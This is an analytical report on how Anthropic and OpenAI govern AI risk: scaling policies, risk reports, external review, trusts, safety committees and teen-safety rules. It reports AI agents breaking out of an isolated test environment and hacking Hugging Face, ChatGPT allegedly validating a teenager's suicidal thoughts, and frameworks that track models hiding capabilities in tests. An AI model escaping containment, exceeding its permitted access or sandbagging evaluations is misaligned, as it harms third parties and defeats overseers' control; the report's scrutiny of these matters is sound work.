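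For other harms, the policy refers to Anthropic's research on AI's effects on society and to its Usage Policy, a set of rules for customers that Anthropic writes and enforces. The latest revision of the Usage Policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, the revision clarifies the rules on deception, weapons and surveillance, and requires high-risk uses in health, law and finance to involve a human who can change Claude's recommendations. It also bans sustained and needless cruelty towards Claude, and Anthropic enforces this ban mainly by letting the model end the conversation.

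A patient harmed because a clinic ignored the rule on human oversight would probably have no contract with Anthropic, and would depend on the company to notice and act. The research may reveal such harms, but it doesn't oblige anyone to fix them. The Responsible Scaling Policy's checks, such as Risk Reports and a channel for staff to report breaches, don't cover the Usage Policy.

Anthropic also uses separate documents to comply with laws such as California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk differently than Anthropic does. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised one of these documents, a "frontier compliance framework", for containing no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists this among several criticisms Calvin made of the company in October.

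### Risk Reports and the Safety Roadmap

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's own specialists write the reports and usually ask for comments from "trusted external parties with relevant expertise". The policy includes no public consultation, although Anthropic has separately asked members of the public how its models should behave. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of whether Anthropic's models are misaligned.

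The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally have the final say. The officer is Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. McCandlish and Amodei each own more than 240 million shares in the company, so the two people who weigh the risk to the public against the benefits also stand to gain a great deal if Anthropic goes ahead. They may still judge fairly, but the policy bars anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic from serving as an outside reviewer, presumably because such an interest can distort judgement.

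The Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". One was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of its bounties. The goal was specific enough that a failure would have been visible, which most frameworks don't offer, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

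### External review

Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version of the report omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. A model that crossed both weapons thresholds but not the research threshold would not trigger a review, however heavily Anthropic redacted the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review.

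Reviewers need significant experience evaluating models for dangerous abilities and reasons to be candid, so a team that depends entirely on AI companies for its income and reputation doesn't qualify. Reviewers also can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic chooses them after consulting its board, and the Trust has to approve the choice.

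Anthropic gives the reviewers the full report, except for anything that the law or its own legal rights require it to remove, and asks them to publish comments within 30 days. They assess the reasoning, evidence and redactions, and may criticise Anthropic as long as they don't disclose its confidential information.

None of the criteria for reviewers concerns affected communities, and the requirement for testing experience would probably exclude a nurses' union or a group representing pandemic survivors. The requirement makes sense for assessing whether a model is hiding its abilities. But the reports also cover whether the risks are worth the benefits, and experience in testing models gives nobody special authority on that. Anthropic already allows different reviewers to handle different sections, so it could relax the requirement for the section on risks and benefits without weakening the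 technical review.

The most detailed outside check so far is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of the August report and saw extensive internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

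One way to reach that threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress. In the policy's illustration, a developer in a normal year uses three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Gains multiply from year to year, so twice the pace means 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year. The public August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The public wording was accurate, but readers could not tell how close the figure was to the limit. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

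The public therefore learned from the review something important that Anthropic had left out. But Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's text. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material, and its review describes the redactions that mattered to its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The worry about other developers is serious, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in withholding the details, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the redactions. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its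 evaluations, but it depends on companies for access and couldn't have done this review without it.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, but it is unclear whether external review is now mandatory, because that requirement applies once a particular model crosses the threshold and Anthropic's finding was a forecast.

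### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this form lets directors pursue profit alongside a public mission and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. That group could include any of the affected communities. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". The company created the Trust partly to fill that gap.

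The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The company's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so ordinary investors can't outvote them. The Trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to act through the directors it elects.

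Version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers, and entitled it to regular briefings. Its most important power under the current version may be over the Risk Report, which the Trust and the board must both approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rivals' models pose anyway. The trustees can therefore block the company in much the same situation for which it dropped its promise to pause.

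How much this matters depends on who decides whether rivals played a "major role" in the company's reasoning, which the policy doesn't specify. Amodei and McCandlish would normally prepare the case. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trustees, without needing their approval. But the trustees elect most of the board, so a determined Trust could probably protect its powers.

Anthropic intends the Trust to have five members, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another trustee, has a background in law, governance and international affairs. The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House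 official.

The sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and trustees have no financial stake in the company, according to its announcement of Cuéllar's appointment. Anthropic's published documents don't appear to give outsiders a way to nominate a trustee or petition for one's removal. People harmed by AI can't replace a trustee who fails to defend them, though a trustee might defend them very well.

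There is a reasonable case for keeping the selection of trustees closed. The Trust is supposed to resist pressure from investors, and an open process could let in a competitor or a hostile government. But Anthropic could invite public health bodies and consumer groups to propose candidates for one of the five seats, and leave the choice to the sitting trustees. That would add little risk of capture and give outsiders at least a small role.

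Shareholders may have more power over the Trust than the public does. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the company went public, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. The prospectus has since disclosed much more about the Trust's voting rights. If stockholders can still override the Trust by an ordinary vote, the founders' 50.1% would largely give them control of that decision.

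### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The short statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed.

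The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is correct, since the commitment to pause is gone. "Quietly" is unfair to the February rewrite, because Anthropic announced and explained it and keeps the old versions on its website. "Quietly" better describes the November threshold finding. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the organisers accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

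Anthropic can have the best framework in the industry and still expose the public to more risk than people would accept, so whether it is "safe" depends on the standard of comparison. The organisers say they singled it out because it is the only company in the AI race that presents itself as a safety company. Anthropic's prospectus gives them some support. In it, the company tells investors that each version of Claude can help build the next, in what it calls a "virtuous cycle".

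Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the statement directly, but Amodei responds to its main charge in an essay of 30 November. Amodei denies that the company's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and argues that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei also proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on self-improving AI. In an earlier reply to Calvin, Amodei listed choices that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

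Some signatories work with people the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't cover. Sarah Gardner co-founded Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, and Mary Rasenberger heads the Authors Guild, which represents American writers. The text they signed is about concentrated power and loss of human control, and contains no demands on behalf of children or writers.

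## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safety committee and community commission

OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general that a committee of its nonprofit parent will be able to stop a model's release, and the committee has already delayed some releases. In 2025 the company asked hundreds of community groups what the nonprofit should do. Their advice mostly influenced grants and doesn't appear to have changed the safety rules.

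### The framework in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety framework, is dated 15 April 2025 and still appears to be in force in December 2026, although OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting it. It covers only "severe harm", which starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

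OpenAI currently tracks three kinds of ability, each with two capability thresholds.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a human |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
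| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards. The company also studies five "research categories" that have no thresholds yet, including nuclear weapons and a model's ability to hide its capabilities during tests.

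The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without consulting the group. The board can reverse that decision. When OpenAI chooses which risks to track, it takes advice "where appropriate" from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. Users and affected communities have no role.

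OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must disclose the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are useful, but being more protective than a reckless competitor doesn't prevent a company from being quite dangerous.

### Five tests and emotional dependence

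OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. It is hard to tell whether emotional dependence on a chatbot meets them, where someone relies on it so heavily that they withdraw from other people or can't cope without it.

1. Plausible. OpenAI must be able to identify a chain of causes leading from frontier AI to severe harm. Dependence probably passes. Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot, 1% become dependent, and dependence causes one extra death a year for every 4,000 of them. That makes 2,000 deaths a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real death rate, but the test requires only a credible pathway.
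2. Measurable. OpenAI must have, or be able to build, tests of the model's abilities that closely track the potential for harm. Dependence probably fails for now. A tester can check in an afternoon how flattering a model is, but dependence develops over weeks and is partly a result of what else is happening in the user's life.
3. Severe. A plausible scenario must reach the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the definition. Dependence passes only if OpenAI adds up separate deaths across all its users, which the definition neither requires nor rules out.
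4. Net new. The harm must have been out of reach, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. This one is debatable. Companion apps and compulsive use of social media already existed, but a fluent companion that was available to almost anyone at any hour did not.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable. People must feel the harm at once, or there must be no feasible way to remedy it. Dependence fails, because it builds up slowly and people can recover. A death is irreversible, though, so the answer changes if OpenAI treats the deaths as the outcome instead of the dependence that led to them.

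A risk has to pass all five tests, so the framework excludes dependence. The fifth test has a sensible purpose, since a company that sees the first cases of a slow harm can still change the product, but may have no second chance after someone releases a pathogen. This only works if the company looks for early cases and acts on them, and changing the product does not help the people already harmed.

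Clinicians and former heavy users could contribute especially to the fifth test, since whether people recover from dependence isn't mainly a question about AI. OpenAI could also make dependence a research category even if it didn't pass the tests. Instead, the company studies emotional well-being outside the framework and has separate rules for teenagers and users in distress, which it tightened after the deaths of young users. Breaking those rules doesn't trigger the framework's ban on release.

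### Persuasion leaves the framework

The first version of the framework had a category for persuasion. Its Critical level, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels that show where content came from. It added that it already bans political manipulation with its products and investigates misuse, and that persuasion risks don't meet the new criteria, but it didn't say which of the five they fail. thezvi found the argument unconvincing. OpenAI's own model o3 generated a similar assessment, with a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category.

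OpenAI's explanation is reasonably convincing for ordinary propaganda, because people were running influence campaigns long before 2021 and a company often learns more by watching for them after release than by testing a model in advance. It is much less convincing for the old Critical level. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would be new and could do enormous damage before society adapted. OpenAI may have thought such a model too unlikely to plan for, but the framework is supposed to prepare for abilities that models don't yet have.

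OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026 in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The document lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI has risk tiers for the other three but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. The document's legal purpose suggests that regulators prompted the return, and there is no sign that the public or OpenAI's own tests did.

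The two documents also set different thresholds for severe harm. The legal definition covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. The earlier example of a power-grid attack that killed two hundred people would meet that definition but fall well short of the Preparedness Framework's threshold. Deaths from emotional dependence would probably not meet even the lower legal threshold, because they wouldn't happen in a single incident.

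OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" (2026) for managing the most serious risks. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, says the legal document is weaker than the framework in some respects. For example, it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases and makes outside testing optional. OpenAI risks a fine in California for breaking the legal document, so the stronger promises in the framework may be harder to enforce.

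### The first Critical model

When OpenAI published version 2, it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. In August 2026 it announced that a model called Astra might have reached that level for cybersecurity.

By then, other OpenAI models had already hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack happened in July, when agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other broke out of a test environment. Not For Private Gain reports that around 700 agents took part and that OpenAI needed a week to realise its models were responsible. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that there was no need to stop it.

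OpenAI paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and began rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described the safeguards it would need. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later.

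OpenAI may have kept its promise if the framework is read literally. The framework requires a halt until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards but doesn't say where, and OpenAI specified them in blog posts. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising safeguards that the framework should have set out in advance. This criticism is fair, because it is easier for a company to set a demanding standard before it has a finished product waiting for release.

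The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI has become substantially more cautious since an accident. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and that it monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

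### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees how the corporation develops and releases models.

No affected community chose any member of OpenAI's safety committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined in September 2026.

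The committee can require the corporation to reduce a risk or stop a release. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. It had also delayed other models by asking for more information. This is better evidence of real power than exists for most safety bodies in the industry, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models were delayed or why. It also isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

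The safety committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. Without staff, they would largely depend on the company's account of what went wrong, the same weakness a youth panel without its own expert would have.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, and doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Christiano also wants the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. That would be easier if the safety committee published its decisions.

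### What the attorneys general required

Delaware and California could influence the restructuring because OpenAI was incorporated in one state and held charitable assets in the other. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and extensive negotiations. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions, of which these matter most for safety:

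- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee stays with the nonprofit, keeps a contractual right of approval over the corporation's safety decisions and can halt releases.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, and at least one other director had to do the same within a year.
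- The corporation provides the nonprofit with staff and resources, and publishes a report on its mission every year.
- OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

The last condition is the only one of the 20 that singles out an affected community. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "partially compliant" with it because the company has taken several protective steps but faces lawsuits claiming they are inadequate. None of the conditions requires OpenAI to consult teenagers or gives anyone outside the company a seat.

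Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second independent director about six weeks before the deadline. But *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board. Those nine are supposed to ignore profit in decisions about safety but pursue it, within the mission, in almost all others. Many decisions, such as whether to delay a release for more testing, involve both safety and profit.

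The states can take OpenAI to court if it falls short. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, which his office called "entirely foreseeable". The suit relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On the five-step scale, Californians therefore come closest to real power over OpenAI through their elected attorney general. That power came from charity and consumer law, which apply regardless of what OpenAI volunteers to do.

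### The Nonprofit Commission

In April 2025, while the attorneys general were still investigating, OpenAI set up a commission to advise on what its nonprofit should do. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to California governors, convened it. OpenAI chose the members: Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the farm workers' union; Monica Lozano and Robert Ross, who had each run a large California foundation; and Jack Oliver, a lawyer and Republican fundraiser. By the company's count, they heard from more than 500 nonprofit and community leaders representing over seven million Americans.

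In July 2025, the commission issued a non-binding report recommending that a nonprofit keep control of OpenAI and immediately receive substantial resources. It wanted the nonprofit to work on economic opportunity and public understanding of AI, and to be open to ordinary people and governed by them.

OpenAI acted fastest on funding, announcing a $50 million fund for community organisations within days. Nearly 3,000 groups applied, and in December 2025 the Foundation gave 208 of them a total of $40.5 million, or about $195,000 each on average, to spend as they saw fit. The grants were probably very useful to small charities, but the whole fund equalled only about 0.025% of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, which was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

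The Foundation has since promised much more. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year on jobs, community support, resilience to AI and curing diseases. Not For Private Gain notes that this is under 1% of the Foundation's stake, while American law would require a private foundation to pay out 5%, or about $10 billion. The Foundation can't easily turn all its shares into cash, but the commission had asked for significant resources immediately.

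The recommendation on control could change little because OpenAI had announced in May, two months before the report, that the nonprofit would stay in charge. OpenAI credited that decision to discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

The Foundation doesn't appear to have adopted the advice to give ordinary people a role in governance. The two directors it added in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. A community representative on the board could have voted on grants and, if appointed to the safety committee, on releases.

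### The coalitions' objections

California nonprofits were organising against the restructuring before the commission existed. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 groups including the San Francisco Foundation, argued that OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets from commercial interests. It asked Bonta to make sure that the full value of those assets went to organisations independent of the company. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening the nonprofit, not selling it, and that it looked forward to advice from community leaders.

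That reply didn't really answer the coalition, which was asking who would control the assets. A commission could have given good advice on how to spend them without settling that question. The commission also put community groups in an awkward position, because many of those with views on OpenAI were potential applicants for its money. The hope of a $195,000 grant gave them a reason to soften any criticism, though some may have spoken freely anyway.

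The commission can't have changed the thresholds, the five tests or the definition of severe harm in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI published that version three months before the commission reported and hadn't updated it by September 2026. In the legal document of May 2026, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from experts and "other stakeholders".

Many of the 500 leaders worked with young, isolated or poor people, and could have said a good deal about whether the framework should cover slow harms such as dependence. OpenAI could fairly respond that it never asked the commission about safety thresholds, and that a food bank has little to contribute on unknown software flaws. It has separately invited the public to comment on how its models should behave.

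The coalitions probably had more effect on safety than the commission did, because they pressed the attorneys general, who had legal power over the restructuring. The attorneys general then secured the nonprofit's control and the safety committee's right to halt a release. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to the coalitions, since Musk, former employees and the states' own lawyers were pushing in a similar direction.

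The Foundation keeps its grantmaking separate from its safety work. It has hired people to run its grant programmes but, as far as is publicly known, has hired nobody to help the safety committee. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the corporation "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

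## OpenAI's rules for teenagers and users in distress

OpenAI handles suicide, self-harm and emotional dependence mainly through rules for ChatGPT that are separate from its Preparedness Framework, because harms that build up slowly tend not to meet the framework's five criteria for inclusion. The people at risk are better organised than most affected communities. Bereaved parents have sued the company and testified to Congress, and child-safety groups test its products. More than 170 clinicians have helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's answers, but the company doesn't appear to have given bereaved families any part in writing its rules.

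### From the Raine lawsuit to ChatGPT for Teens

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death. In a court filing that November, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than a hundred times and that he had broken its terms of use.

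A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company would send some conversations that showed acute distress to models that apply its safety guidelines more consistently, and would take advice from more than 90 physicians across 30 countries. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into several chatbot companies the same month. On 16 September, Matthew Raine testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside two mothers whose sons had used Character.AI, another company's chatbot. That day OpenAI said it was building a system to estimate users' ages, and by the end of the month it had released parental controls.

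In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In January 2026 it began automatically restricting accounts that a machine-learning model classified as probably belonging to minors, based on signals such as when the user was active and what they talked about.

The current rules date from 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of the chatbot that switches on for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. This version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. The alerts already covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and now also cover eating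 disorders.

OpenAI had worked with mental health experts since before the Raines sued, so the lawsuit was not the only reason for its safeguards. But ChatGPT had been available for nearly three years without parental controls, and OpenAI introduced them within five weeks of the suit. The timing suggests that legal and political pressure largely determined when OpenAI added the safeguards, while the advisers influenced how they worked.

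### Who advised the company

| Group | Size | Who chose the members | Known influence | Power over the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | More than 170 | OpenAI | Wrote ideal answers and rated ChatGPT's | Advice |
| Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Eight, later six | OpenAI | Order of parental controls, tone of alerts | Advice |
| Common Sense Media | One organisation | Independent of OpenAI | Terms of a proposed California law | None over ChatGPT itself |
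| Young people | Not published | Not published | Input on study settings | Advice |
| Bereaved families | No known consultation | – | Lawsuits and testimony | Only through the courts |

OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed whether it pays the clinicians or the council, and neither group has a public record of its advice.

The clinicians had the most detailed influence on the rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says they came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies to messages about mental health, and others compared different models' replies or commented on the company's general approach. OpenAI then used detailed guides to good and bad answers to train and test ChatGPT. The company kept control of its definitions, which it reviewed with outside experts.

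OpenAI announced the Expert Council on 14 October 2025, a few weeks after the Federal Trade Commission began its inquiry. Its members mostly study psychology, psychiatry or how people use computers. One of them, the former paediatrician Robert Ross, had also served on OpenAI's nonprofit commission. The most obvious gap was the lack of a suicide prevention expert, which the news article *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* reported at the time. Some members may know a good deal about suicide from their other work, but it was odd to leave out a specialist seven weeks after the Raine lawsuit.

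OpenAI had already consulted some of the members about parental controls. They helped the company decide which controls to build first and how to notify parents, and OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) credits them with shaping the tone of the alerts. This was useful, since a badly worded alert could start an argument when a teenager is already in distress, but it is a fairly small contribution compared with deciding what should trigger an alert or whether 13-year-olds should have the product at all. The company says it remains "responsible for the decisions we make".

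The council had eight members at launch, according to *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* in Becker's Behavioral Health. OpenAI's page later listed six, omitting the members from Stanford and Oxford without explanation.

Teenagers came into the process late. OpenAI says expert guidance and "teen input" led it to make Study Hours flexible, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*. During Study Hours, ChatGPT starts new chats by tutoring pupils instead of giving them answers, but a pupil can leave the tutoring mode by deleting a tag from a message. Teenagers may well prefer to have this option, though many parents probably wouldn't want them to. Study Hours is the only feature for which OpenAI is known to have credited teenagers.

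In October 2026, seven weeks after ChatGPT for Teens launched, OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* announced a teen AI council. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) reports that the company also promised three years of support to the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital and its independent student council. A hospital is a better host for such a group than OpenAI. But the lab's research director, David Bickham, sits on OpenAI's Expert Council, so at least one of the company's advisers now works for an organisation it funds.

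### The dispute over adult mode

The sharpest known disagreement between OpenAI and its advisory council was about "adult mode", a plan to allow erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the plan within hours of the council's launch. In January 2026 the council unanimously objected, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Members argued that erotica could make users unhealthily dependent on the chatbot, and that minors would find a way to use adult mode.

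OpenAI's age-detection system had reportedly mistaken about 12% of minors for adults at times. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would mean treating about 12 million of them as adults.

OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead despite its concerns. In March it postponed adult mode and then shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision partly to the advisers. But staff and investors had also objected, and OpenAI cited technical problems and a wish to focus on other products. The council got the outcome it wanted, but it is impossible to tell how much its vote mattered.

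The public learned of the vote from a newspaper. If the council could publish advice that OpenAI rejects, parents would at least know that the company's own experts thought a feature was unsafe. This power would fall well short of a veto, but it would make the council much harder to ignore.

### The agreement with Common Sense Media

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, could appeal directly to voters, an ability OpenAI's chosen advisers lacked. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill to restrict children's access to companion chatbots. Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure on children and AI, and OpenAI put forward a rival one. On 9 January 2026, Common Sense announced that the two were jointly backing a single measure, which it called the strongest of its kind in the country. The proposal included age checks,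 parental controls and independent safety audits.

This goes beyond consultation on the scale of involvement, because OpenAI had to negotiate with an organisation it hadn't picked and couldn't dismiss. Without a deal, both sides faced an expensive campaign that either might lose. OpenAI presumably also preferred a law it had helped draft over whatever Common Sense might have won alone.

Parents and teenagers didn't elect Common Sense to represent them, and a negotiator can trade away something that the people it represents care about. The agreement also concerned a proposed law, so it didn't by itself change ChatGPT. It is evidence that outside pressure led OpenAI to negotiate, but only weak evidence about whether the terms were good.

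### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of crisis, along with the effect of an update to its default model earlier that month.

| | Share of weekly users | Fall in faulty answers, live use | Fall in faulty answers, clinicians' ratings | Automated test score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
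| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

These small percentages represent many people. Four months later, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the same share applied, about 1.35 million people a week would have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That doesn't mean ChatGPT made them suicidal, since many people in distress will turn to whatever is available. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are rare, small changes in method can change the estimates a lot, and that some people fall into more than one category.

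The improvement is probably real, because three kinds of measurement found it, but its size is harder to judge. In live use, OpenAI compared the new model with the 15 August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with an older model, GPT-4o, on more than 1,800 answers to difficult messages. OpenAI published only the relative fall for live use. A 65% fall could take the rate of faulty answers from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and a million people in crisis would receive ten times as many faulty answers in the first case as in the second.

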